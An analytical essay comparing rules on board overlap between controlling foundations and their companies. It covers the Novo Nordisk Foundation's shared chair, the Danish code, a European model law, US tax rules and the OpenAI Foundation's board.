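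The foundation also has its own rules for the group, which are stricter than recommendation 2.3.5. Its board approved the *Novo Group Governance Principles* on 6 November 2025, eight days before the extraordinary general meeting. Under these principles, Novo Nordisk and Novonesis must have independent chairs. A person may sit on two boards at different levels of the group only if one board is directly above the other. A foundation director may therefore join the board of Novo Holdings but not that of Novo Nordisk.

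Sørensen's appointment breaks both rules. It also breaks a third, which requires the foundation's chair or vice chair to be chair or vice chair of Novo Holdings. The board may make exceptions if they are "strictly necessary" for the foundation to be a responsible and capable owner. Exceptions must be temporary, and the board must review them every year.

The board justifies the exception in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions*, where it finds that the need for a chair with deep experience of the group "currently outweighs" the need for an arm's-length relationship. This is a looser test than strict necessity, which would also have required the board to explain why no independent candidate could do the job.

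The board expects Sørensen to serve for two to three years, until some time between November 2027 and November 2028. He is to support the new management in its restructuring and find a chair who can lead the company into the 2030s. The end date is less certain because he has considerable influence over when the search succeeds.

The Danish code did not require the foundation to give any of these reasons, because the foundation had followed recommendation 2.3.5. Sharing a chair departed only from a stricter standard that the foundation had set for itself.

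### The owner's duty to act

The foundation's main argument is that it has a duty to look after the company. Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Holdings' *Engaged Ownership in relation to Novo Nordisk A/S and Novozymes A/S* (2019) had already stated that the foundation's bylaws imply an obligation to both companies as their owner. The bylaws also require the foundation to provide a stable basis for the companies' operations. It therefore cannot easily sell its shares when a company is in trouble.

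Novo Nordisk was in difficulty. Its share of the world market for diabetes treatment fell from 33.7 to 30.1 percent in 2025, and it expected sales and operating profit to fall by 4 to 12 percent in 2026. If the foundation board believed the company board was responding too slowly, it would have struggled to defend leaving that board in place until March.

The first part of the dispute is also what one would hope for from a foundation whose board is separate from the company's. None of the foundation's directors sat on the company board, so the foundation was free to judge that board from outside, and it acted when it was dissatisfied. This fits Hansmann and Thomsen's finding that companies with more distant foundations replace their chief executives more often, although Sørensen had by then attended company board meetings as an observer for several months. Recommendation 2.3.5 does not count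 observers, so he could follow the discussions without adding to the overlap.

But the duty to act supports replacing the company board more clearly than it supports making the foundation's chair the new chair. The foundation could have elected the same directors with a different chair. De Jong was an obvious alternative because he knew the group, and the foundation regarded him as independent, but he already chaired Novonesis.

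The foundation's case for Sørensen rests on his experience. He was the company's chief executive for sixteen years, so he needs little time to understand the business. The two boards are also less likely to spend months negotiating when the same person leads both. These advantages are greatest in a crisis, but that is also when the foundation most needs someone to tell it if the new plan is failing.

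### Independence and the other shareholders

Critics objected mainly to the concentration of power. Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman's Power Grab Leaves No Doubt About Who's in Charge* (2025) described Sørensen as having power over both the company and its controlling shareholder, after almost a decade of influence behind the scenes.

Sørensen now helps choose the people who should judge his work at the company. The company board answers to Novo Holdings, which manages the controlling shares. The foundation board, which Sørensen chairs, elects the Novo Holdings board. He also chairs the foundation board's nomination committee, which reviews candidates for the Novo Holdings board.

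The foundation has some safeguards against this. Sørensen left Novo Holdings so that he would not chair boards at all three levels of the group. In its FAQ on governance in the Novo Group, the foundation says that its board elects the chair every year by simple majority, and that directors leave the room when the board discusses their own position. The second rule should work well when the board decides whether to re-elect him. It is less clear whether he would have to leave when the board discusses the company's results or strategy, though those discussions also concern his work.

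The foundation's other directors could outvote its chair, though whether they would is harder to predict. Just after the extraordinary general meeting, six of the foundation's ten directors had no seat at any subsidiary. That was the smallest possible majority, so they could outvote the four overlapping directors only if all six agreed. By September 2026 there were eight directors without a subsidiary seat, and they could lose two votes and still have a majority.

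The other shareholders also lost much of their protection on the company board. Before the dispute, two of its eight shareholder-elected directors held posts at Novo Holdings, and none held posts at the foundation. After the meeting, three of the five (Sørensen, Kutay and Meelby Jensen) held posts at one or the other. The foundation and the new board planned to put forward three more candidates in March 2026, which would lower the proportion to three of eight if nobody else left.

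The foundation writes in its own principles that an independent chair gives other shareholders assurance of objective oversight. This matters most when the foundation's interests differ from theirs. Suppose Novo Nordisk buys a company that Novo Holdings owns outright and pays DKK 1 billion too much. Novo Holdings gains DKK 1 billion as the seller and loses DKK 281 million through its 28.1 percent stake in the buyer. Its net gain is DKK 719 million, which the other shareholders lose. Such a deal is possible because Novo Holdings has stakes in many life science companies, and an independent chair would have no reason to favour the seller.

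Sørensen owns shares in Novo Nordisk, which gives him some of the same interests as the outside investors. But he also has a personal reason to remain the company's chair, because the post pays about DKK 3.5 million a year, compared with DKK 1.56 million for the chair of the foundation. The foundation board has to decide when he should leave the company post.

### The opposite course at Carlsberg

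Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said in June 2026 that she would never do what Sørensen had done. She told the business newspaper Børsen that the affair had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). In her view, the board has to understand the market, the foundation needs the right advisers ready in case of a crisis, and Carlsberg has to know where the foundation's "red lines" are.

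Such preparation would give a foundation some of the knowledge and speed that Novo Nordisk's owner sought from a shared chair. It would not help much if the company board understood the foundation's wishes but refused to follow them. In that case the Carlsberg Foundation could also replace the company board, but it would need to find a chair from outside its own board.

The comparison also shows a weakness in recommendation 2.3.5. By its measure, the Carlsberg Foundation, with two of its five directors on Carlsberg's board, is closer to its company than the Novo Nordisk Foundation, with one of ten, even though the Carlsberg Foundation and Carlsberg have different chairs.

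Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told Kongskov that the affair could harm international investors' view of Danish foundations that own listed companies. If he is right, investors may also pay less for shares in companies controlled by other foundations, because they expect a foundation to put its own chair in charge during a crisis, even if it has promised not to.

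### The code and the law since the dispute

The Committee wrote the current edition of the code before the dispute. The changes to the Commercial Foundations Act that the minister and the press described in 2026 did not concern shared chairs. The Act bars a foundation's chair from being an executive of a subsidiary, but this did not affect Sørensen because he joined the company's board of directors, not its executive board.

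The 2011 ban on shared chairs at savings banks is a Danish precedent for a stricter rule. The Committee could add one sentence recommending against shared chairs at all operating subsidiaries. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could still have appointed Sørensen under such a recommendation, but it would have had to explain why it did not comply. It has already published most of that explanation in its list of exceptions, so the change would matter more for foundations without such principles.

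## Similar rules in a European model law and US tax law

A Danish foundation may exceed the limit on board overlap if it explains why. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a draft that parliaments are free to adopt, would make some limits on overlap binding. The United States has had a binding rule since 2018, but it applies only to certain charities and works through the tax system.

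### The European model law

The Institute is an independent nonprofit organisation in Vienna that drafts proposals for European legislation. Its model law has 27 articles on "enterprise foundations", its term for foundations that control a business, followed by explanatory remarks, tax principles and a short list of best-practice recommendations. A parliament could enact the model law in full or only some of its articles, and the EU could also offer it as an optional form alongside national law.

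The draft has strong ties to Denmark. Steen Thomsen, co-author of the study of distance between foundations and their companies, wrote it with the German law professor Anne Sanders and Mark Ørberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation and several other Danish foundations helped fund the work. The draft is stricter than the Danish code on some points, though these foundations might have preferred a lenient one.

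### Who may sit on the foundation board

Under Article 13, neither the directors and executives of a subsidiary nor the foundation's own managing directors may appoint anyone to the foundation board. The Danish Act already has a similar ban for subsidiaries. A foundation board may still place its own members on the company board.

Article 16 goes further than Danish law by barring managing directors of the foundation, or of any company it owns, from the foundation board. The Danish ban covers only the foundation's chair and deputy chair, so an ordinary foundation director can be the company's chief executive. That person then helps supervise the company board that is supposed to supervise them. The European Law Institute compares its rule to German company law, which strictly separates a company's supervisory board from its management board.

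Article 17 requires at least two foundation directors, or one on a board of three, to be independent of the founders, the founding family, the foundation's managers, and the directors and managers of its companies. It closes a gap in the Danish code, which treats overlap and independence as separate tests, by requiring the same person to meet both conditions.

Article 17 is weaker in other respects. The Danish code recommends that a third of the directors be independent, which is three on a board of nine, while the European minimum is two however large the board. The article also has no twelve-year limit and no waiting period for former executives, so a chief executive who retired from the company last month could count as independent.

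### The rule against a majority

Article 17 also contains a rule close to the Danish one. Neither company directors, nor managers, nor founders and their relatives may make up a majority of the foundation board. The same applies to other directors with business, family or other ties to the founder or to each other. These limits apply "unless otherwise specified" in the charter.

On a board of *n* directors, *k* company directors are not a majority as long as

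*k ≤ n/2*.

The Danish limit, on its more natural reading, is *k < n/2*. The two limits are the same for boards with an odd number of members, but on a board of six the European rule allows three company directors and the Danish one allows two. Article 15 gives the foundation's chair two votes when the board is evenly split, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the chair is one of the three company directors, those three can therefore outvote the other three members by voting together.

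It is less clear whether the different groups count together. Suppose a board of nine has three company directors, three members of the founding family and three people with no such ties. No single group has a majority, but the first two together have six of the nine seats. The wording of Article 17 seems to support counting each group separately, as does the Institute's best-practice recommendation 4.4, under which "no single party" should form a majority.

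In its explanatory remarks on Article 17, the Institute writes that managers of the foundation or its companies must not make up a majority of the board, which could suggest that a few of them may join. But Article 16 bars managing directors from the board, and the remarks on that article confirm the ban. The majority rule can still matter for lower-level managers, such as a head of sales, whom Article 16 does not appear to cover.

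### What would be binding

The table shows the status each rule would have in a country that enacted the whole model law.

| Rule | Status | Can the charter set it aside? |
|---|---|---|
| Company boards may not appoint foundation directors (Article 13) | Binding | No |
| Managing directors may not sit on the foundation board (Article 16) | Binding | No |
| Company directors may not form a majority (Article 17) | Binding by default | Yes |
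| At least two directors, or one of three, must be free of ties (Article 17) | Binding | No |
| No single party should form a majority (recommendation 4.4) | Advice | Not applicable, but the board must explain a departure |

A founder could therefore write a charter under which seven of nine foundation directors also sit on the company board, as long as the other two are free of ties and none of the seven is a managing director. The foundation would break no binding rule, but it would depart from recommendation 4.4, which has no exception for charters, and would have to explain this publicly. The European system would work much like the Danish one for such a foundation.

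The Institute kept the majority rule flexible because foundations have different purposes. A founder who wants the foundation to support the family may reasonably want relatives to control its board. This is a good reason to let a charter allow a majority of relatives, but a weaker reason to let it allow a majority of company directors. The Institute writes that independence from the operating company is especially important. It accepts some overlap as a source of business knowledge and values, as long as independent directors balance the insiders.

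Boards would also have to explain more than in Denmark. Under Article 20, a foundation must publicly explain whether and how it complies with each recommendation, which the Institute calls "comply-and-explain". A board with three company directors among its seven members would have to describe how it meets the recommendation, most easily by giving the number, rather than simply writing "followed".

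If a foundation breached a binding rule, the supervising authority could order its board to correct the breach. If the board failed to do so, Article 23 would let the authority impose penalties, sue directors on the foundation's behalf or cancel unlawful decisions. The authority could also remove directors for severe misconduct if other measures had failed. The Danish authority has no such powers to enforce recommendation 2.3.5.

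The model law would also turn some Danish advice into law. Article 18 bans subsidiaries from paying bonuses to foundation directors, a practice the Danish Committee discourages only in a comment. Under Article 17, directors with no interest in the matter must approve any deal between the foundation or its companies and a foundation director. An independent auditor must assess the deal, and the price must be fair. The Danish code recommends disclosing such deals.

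### Why US law limits foundation ownership

The US rule on overlap is an exception to a much broader restriction. Since 1969, section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code has limited how much of a business a private foundation may own. The foundation and its "disqualified persons", who include large donors, foundation managers and their relatives, may together hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares. The limit rises to 35 percent if someone else has effective control of the company. A foundation that receives a larger stake as a gift or bequest normally has five years to reduce it, and the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, can allow another five.

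Congress limited foundations' business holdings to stop people from keeping control of a business by giving it to a foundation, as the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Advancing Philanthropic Goals While Divesting Excess Business Holdings* explains. *Private Foundations and Business Ownership* (2018), by the law firm Farrell Fritz, says the limit prevents an owner from giving shares to a foundation to reduce estate and gift taxes while the family still controls the company through the foundation's board.

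Novo Holdings' stake in Novo Nordisk would be far over the limit if a US private foundation owned it.

### The exception for Newman's Own

The actor Paul Newman left his food company, Newman's Own, to his foundation, which gives away all the profits. According to CT Mirror (2018), the foundation had donated $512 million by early 2018, but its extended deadline for giving up the company ran out that November. The foundation had considered selling the company.

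Lawmakers nearly included an exception in the tax reform of December 2017, but the Senate parliamentarian made them remove it because every provision in that bill had to have a large enough effect on government revenue. The exception would probably have had very little. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Chairman’s Mark of a Proposal to Provide an Exception* (2015) estimated that an earlier version would have a "negligible" effect. Congress later put the exception in a budget act, which President Trump signed on 9 February 2018 (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2018).

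In its report on a forerunner bill, *Philanthropic Enterprise Act of 2015* (2015), the Senate Finance Committee wrote that it wanted to encourage people to leave whole businesses to charity while preventing their heirs from benefiting improperly. Farrell Fritz, however, concluded that the law was meant to help one taxpayer, Newman's Own.

### The conditions for owning a whole business

To use the exception in section 4943(g), a foundation must hold all the voting shares throughout the tax year and must not have bought any of its stake. The 2015 bill covered only businesses left at death, but the final law also allows gifts from living donors. Within 120 days of the end of the year, the business must pay the foundation an amount equal to its net operating income, after tax and a reasonable reserve for its own needs.

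The business must also operate independently of the donor. No substantial contributor to the foundation, or relative of one, may be a director, manager, employee or contractor of the business, or owe it money.

The last condition concerns the foundation board. A majority of its members must be people who are neither directors or officers of the business nor relatives of a substantial contributor. If *k* foundation directors hold such posts at the business and *r* are relatives of a contributor, the foundation meets the condition when

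*k + r < n/2*.

Nobody falls into both groups, because relatives are banned from working at the business. When no relatives sit on the foundation board, the formula is the same as the Danish limit. Each relative on the board reduces the number of overlapping directors allowed by one. Read literally, the condition covers a contributor's relatives but not the contributor, so a living donor could sit on the foundation board without reducing that number.

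The US and Danish rules also have different purposes. The Danish Committee wants foundation directors to be able to judge the company from a distance, whereas the Senate committee was mainly worried about private benefit. According to Farrell Fritz, the independence conditions are also meant to keep the foundation's managers from neglecting its charitable work because they are busy running a business. The payout condition leaves company directors on the foundation board little room to keep profits in the company, except by arguing for a larger reserve.

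The Danish evidence gives little support to the US board test as a way to improve profits. Hansmann and Thomsen found almost no link between distance and profit in companies that a foundation owned outright, the only companies that can qualify for the US exception. The test may still protect the charity from the donor's family, but the study did not measure this.

### Which charities the US rule covers

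Section 4943 applies to private foundations, which usually get their money from a few sources, such as one person, family or company. It generally does not apply to public charities, which include churches, many schools and hospitals, and charities with broad financial support from the public. A public charity that owns a business therefore needs no exception and does not have to pass the board test.

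The law treats donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors advise on grants) and some organisations that support other charities as private foundations when applying the ownership limit. These funds and organisations cannot use the exception, and neither can certain charitable trusts. The limit does not apply to a business functionally related to the foundation's charitable work, or to one that gets at least 95 percent of its income from passive sources such as interest and rent.

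### What a breach costs

A foundation that fails the board test loses the exception, so the ordinary ownership limit applies again, but it is not fined for having the wrong directors.

Suppose a foundation owns all of a company worth $100 million, the deadline for disposing of the donated shares has passed, and no disqualified person owns any shares. The foundation may keep 20 percent, so its excess holding is worth $80 million. It owes a first tax of 10 percent of the excess, or $8 million, for each tax year in the period concerned. If it still has the excess when the IRS assesses this tax or sends formal notice of it, it owes a second tax of 200 percent, or $160 million, which is more than the whole company is worth.

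The second tax is meant to force a sale, not to raise money. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, a foundation can avoid it by reducing the excess to zero within a correction period. If the foundation also had reasonable cause for the breach, it can avoid the first tax too. The IRS refers here to disposing of shares, and it is less clear whether a foundation could cure the breach by replacing a few directors.

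The foundation must meet the board test "at all times" during the tax year. As in Denmark, a single resignation can push a board over the limit. The consequence is much more serious in the US because, on a strict reading, the foundation loses the exception for the whole year, even if it fills the seat within a month. A foundation that relies on the exception would be wise to keep at least one more unconnected director than the test requires.

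### One board under three tests

Suppose a founder has given a foundation all the shares in a toolmaker, which pays its profits to the foundation every year. The foundation has nine directors. Four also hold posts at the toolmaker, one as its chief executive and three as ordinary members of its board. The other five have no ties to the company, the founder or each other. The chief executive is not related to the founder and is not the foundation's chair or deputy chair. The foundation's charter has no special rules on who may sit on its board.

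The foundation follows the Danish recommendation because five of its nine directors have no post at the company. The other four, including the chief executive, each count as one overlapping director. Four is the most the recommendation allows on this board, so the board does not have to explain the overlap.

Under the European model law, the same foundation breaks Article 16 because its board cannot include the chief executive, who would have to give up one of the two posts. It meets the other requirements because the four company directors are not a majority and five directors have no ties.

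In the US, the foundation passes the board test. The chief executive is an officer of the business and counts toward the limit, but may stay. The answer would be different if the founder were the chief executive, because a substantial contributor may not work for the business, whoever sits on the foundation board.

Small changes to the board produce other results.

| Foundation board | Denmark, 2.3.5 | European model law, Articles 16 and 17 | US, board test in 4943(g) |
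|---|---|---|---|
| Four of nine overlap, including the chief executive | Follows | Fails | Passes |
| Four of nine overlap, none of them a manager | Follows | Passes | Passes |
| Four of nine overlap, none of them a manager, and a fifth director is the founder's daughter | Follows | Passes if the groups count separately | Fails |
| Four of eight overlap after a resignation, none of them a manager | Does not follow | Passes | Fails |

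Under the Danish recommendation, the founder's daughter does not count as connected because she has no post at the company. She does count in the US, which leaves only four of the nine directors without ties. The resignation leaves the board evenly split. That does not meet the Danish recommendation or the US rule, which both call for a majority of unconnected directors, but it meets the European rule, which requires only that company directors not be a majority.

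All three tests allow the same person to chair both boards. Lars Rebien Sørensen's two posts would not have broken Article 16, because the chair of a company's board is not its managing director.

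## How far OpenAI's two boards overlap

The OpenAI Foundation, a US charity, controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In late October 2026, nine of the charity's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The Danish recommendation allows five on a board of that size.

### The foundation and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC in a restructuring announced on 28 October 2025.

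"PBC" stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects, not just its shareholders. OpenAI Group has the same mission as the foundation.

When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, valued the stake at close to $200 billion.

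OpenAI's foundation owns 26 percent of the company but can choose its board without the other investors' votes that a shareholder of that size would normally need. It can do this because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice (2025) recorded that the foundation's board has the sole power to appoint company directors and can also remove them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a similar stake in its company, but it has to outvote the other shareholders at a general meeting to elect directors.

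The OpenAI Foundation can remove directors, but so can others, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025. The foundation therefore cannot be sure of keeping a director it wants, although it alone would choose the replacement.

The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. At present, nine people could request this approval as company directors and then cast nine of the foundation board's eleven votes on whether to give it. The foundation keeps its rights for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its board can decide to give them up.

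### Its tax status

The foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Despite its name, it is a public charity, not a private foundation. It filed as a public charity in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies after the restructuring.

The US limit on business holdings and the board test in section 4943(g) therefore do not apply to the foundation. Unlike most large private foundations, it also does not have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Even if it were a private foundation, it could not use the 4943(g) exception, because it does not own the whole company.

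### Who sits on the boards

The foundation's board reached eleven members on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published on the first anniversary of the restructuring, still counted eleven in late October.

| Director | Background | Foundation board | Company board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of the AI company Sierra | Chair | Chair |
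| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Member | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Technology executive | Member | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician and former head of the Gates Foundation | Member | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Member | Member |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Member | Member |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Member | Member |
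| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Member | Member |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Member | Member |
| Zico Kolter | Computer science professor | Member | Observer without a vote |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Member | Observer without a vote |

Nine people sit on both boards. OpenAI names no company director from outside the foundation's board, so these nine appear to make up the whole company board.

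Observers do not count, so nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company board, four more than the limit. Doubts about how to count, such as whether an even split passes, make no difference here. To follow the recommendation, the foundation would have to take four of the nine off the company board. If all nine stayed, it would need eight more directors without company seats, bringing its board to nineteen.

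Taylor chairs both boards, as Lars Rebien Sørensen does at the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk. The Danish recommendation allows this. The Danish Act would also let Altman stay on the foundation's board as an ordinary director, but Article 16 of the European model law would require him to give up one of his posts.

Altman has also held the top executive post at the OpenAI Foundation, and signed its 2024 tax return in November 2025 as director, president and CEO. The foundation has since hired its own finance chief and director of operations and begun looking for an executive director. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported that the foundation had not yet appointed a chief executive.

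### Changes since October 2025

The foundation board that OpenAI announced in October 2025 had nine members. They were Altman and the eight independent directors listed in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman and the economist Larry Summers. All except Kolter were to sit on the company board too.

By June 2026 Summers was no longer on OpenAI's list. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards, and in September Christiano joined the foundation's board only.

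| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company board | Most that recommendation 2.3.5 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| From 9 September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 5 |

In the first year, the share of the foundation's directors who also sat on the company's board fell from 89 percent to 82 percent, although their number rose from eight to nine.

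The balance of votes has hardly changed. In October 2025 a majority of the foundation's board was five, so Kolter would have needed four company directors on his side to win a vote against the others. After Vélez and Vince joined in July, a majority was six and he would have needed five. With Christiano's appointment a majority is still six, so Kolter and Christiano together need four. Under the Danish limit, the directors without company seats could win a vote without any company director's support.

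### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the restructuring. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business but dropped that plan after discussions with the attorneys general. California signed its memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Delaware announced the next day that it would not object, and published its conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

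Both states set the same minimum number, in slightly different words:

- **Delaware:** Within one year of the restructuring, the foundation must have at least two directors who do not serve on the company board. One of them is the chair of its Safety and Security Committee.
- **California:** The committee's chair may not be a company director. Within one year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair must serve only on the foundation's board. (NFP is the memorandum's abbreviation for the nonprofit.)

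Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline of 28 October 2026. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition. Whether it meets California's depends on what "current" means. He qualifies if it means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, but not if it means a director at the time of the agreement, because he joined almost a year later. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he meets the condition, though it concludes that the foundation did the bare minimum.

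OpenAI had described the change as a second foundation director giving up a company seat to become an observer. None of the original directors appears to have done so. If one had, and Christiano had also joined, the overlap would now be eight of eleven.

The Danish recommendation is much stricter. Under it, a foundation board of nine, the size OpenAI announced in 2025, needs at least five directors without company seats, and a board of eleven needs six. The states' minimum is two whatever the board's size, which would be a majority only on a board of three. The foundation could appoint ten more people to both boards without breaching the states' conditions on overlap.

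However, the states' number is harder to avoid than the Danish recommendation. A Danish foundation whose boards overlapped as much as OpenAI's could keep them if it explained why, but OpenAI accepted the states' number in a signed agreement and consented to let a San Francisco court settle disputes about it.

Neither state's conditions prevent Taylor from chairing both boards or Altman from sitting on both. To manage the conflict that shared directors face, California requires them to take yearly training on their duties to each organization, from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. On safety and security questions, both states require company directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This should reduce the conflict on those questions, but shared directors still have two sets of duties on other matters, such as how much support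 the company should give the charity.

California also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but a director can be independent and still sit on the foundation's board. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have ties that could compromise their judgement. The company board decides whether a director has such ties. In June 2026 the foundation had eight directors. OpenAI described all of them except Altman as independent, and all except Kolter also sat on the company board.

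### Where the safety committee sits

The main separation the states secured is at the Safety and Security Committee, a foundation committee that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company board and its committees, and he receives the information company directors get. This lets him follow the business closely without helping to make the decisions he reviews.

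According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that other delays had followed when it asked for more data, and that nobody had resisted its use of its authority. The coalition welcomed this but noted that the public does not know when or why the delays happened.

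Christiano also sits on the committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The committee is still not fully separate from the company. Its members are all foundation directors, and any member other than Kolter or Christiano is also a company director. The foundation's full board can apparently also change the committee's authority, because the California memorandum only requires the board to notify the attorney general before any material change. Nine of the board's eleven members are directors of the company the committee oversees.

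Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they may depend heavily on what the company's employees tell them.

### OpenAI's reasons for sharing directors

OpenAI says shared directors are meant to keep the company's business results aligned with its mission and to "avoid fragmented governance".

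OpenAI does not explain that phrase, but it presumably refers to two boards pulling the company in different directions. For example, the company board might spend months negotiating a large investment that the foundation's board then rejects. This is much less likely if nine people sit on both boards. The foundation can replace company directors who refuse to follow its wishes, so even separate boards would not leave OpenAI in deadlock, and sharing directors mainly avoids delay and argument.

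In a blog post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Taylor defended the link between the charity and the business by arguing that the foundation's stake becomes more valuable as the company succeeds, which gives the foundation more money for philanthropy. This is a reason for the foundation to own shares but not much of a reason to share directors, since a foundation with a completely separate board would benefit just as much from a higher share price.

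In *Built to benefit everyone*, its announcement of the restructuring, OpenAI called the result the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry today". It based the claim on the foundation's control but did not address there whether control works better with shared or separate directors.

When Christiano joined, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It left him off the company board, but did not say that such people should stay off it.

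### The critics

The Chronicle of Philanthropy collected objections from several nonprofit leaders in January 2026, when Kolter was the only foundation director without a company seat. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the arrangement "does not speak to independent decision-making". She compared it with California's health insurers, which became for-profit companies in the 1990s only after their charitable assets went to separately governed foundations. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because those foundations were not meant to control the insurers, while the OpenAI Foundation has to supervise the company as well as give money away.

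Orson Aguilar, who heads the nonprofit LatinoProsperity and helps lead the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked whether the charity was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". He struggled to see how essentially the same board could follow a charitable mission and maximise a company's profits. OpenAI would answer that its company has the same mission as the charity, but their interests can still differ. The California memorandum requires the company to give the foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. With the present boards, nine directors would be settling a dispute between two organisations they owe duties to.

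Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose how directors have handled such conflicts and whether the foundation's board has its own lawyers. The request is modest, and the answers would help outsiders judge whether the nine directors ever act differently in their two roles.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His claim was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, although he soon returned. Kolter's later testimony is also evidence against it, at least on safety.

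Some critics hold up the Novo Nordisk Foundation as a better model. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported their view that it has a "fully independent board", but by then the foundation's chair had also been chairing Novo Nordisk for two months. Still, only one of the foundation's ten directors sat on Novo Nordisk's board, while eight of the nine directors OpenAI had announced for its foundation three months earlier also sat on its company board.

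Other objections concern directors' outside business interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Taylor's company Sierra is an OpenAI partner, and Altman and D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties would remain if the directors sat only on the foundation board. The Danish limit on overlap would not remove them, because the code treats business ties as a matter of independence.

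## Whether the Danish rule would work for AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation would only have to take four of its directors off the company board to follow recommendation 2.3.5. It is harder to predict whether the charity would then control the company any better. The Danish limit is part of a system with a specialised authority, a yearly duty to report, and foundations that mostly want their companies to grow, while a US charity that controls an AI company works under different conditions.

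### Owning a company for its income or its conduct

Ofer Eldar, a law professor at Berkeley, and Mark Ørberg, who helped write the European model law, have compared OpenAI with the European foundations. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. In the "income-generating" model, the nonprofit wants profits to spend on its charitable work. Eldar and Ørberg put Novo Nordisk in this category, and argue that such companies try to maximise the value of their cash flows just as their competitors do. In the "socially oriented" model, the nonprofit controls the company to make sure the company itself pursues a social mission. Their example is OpenAI before its restructuring.

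An income-generating company may keep profits that should have reached the charity, while a socially oriented company may drift from its mission, especially if outside investors influence its managers.

The case for distance between the boards is stronger in the second model. A brewery and its foundation have mostly the same interests, and they are most likely to disagree about dividends. The board of an AI charity may have to tell a healthy company to give up revenue, for example by holding back a finished AI model because its safety tests are incomplete. A director who has spent a year on the company board planning the launch is badly placed to make that decision.

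However, OpenAI may now be closer to the first, income-generating model. Eldar and Ørberg wrote most of their article before OpenAI's restructuring took effect, but they add in a note that it appears to move the company in that direction. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit shares whose returns will pay for health research and work on AI resilience. They also argue in a Bloomberg Law opinion piece, which Copenhagen Business School summarises, that OpenAI's structure increasingly resembles that of European enterprise foundations.

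According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's mission took priority over profit in all decisions until October 2025, and it still does in decisions on safety and security. The OpenAI Foundation therefore has to restrain the company in those decisions while its grants depend on the company's success.

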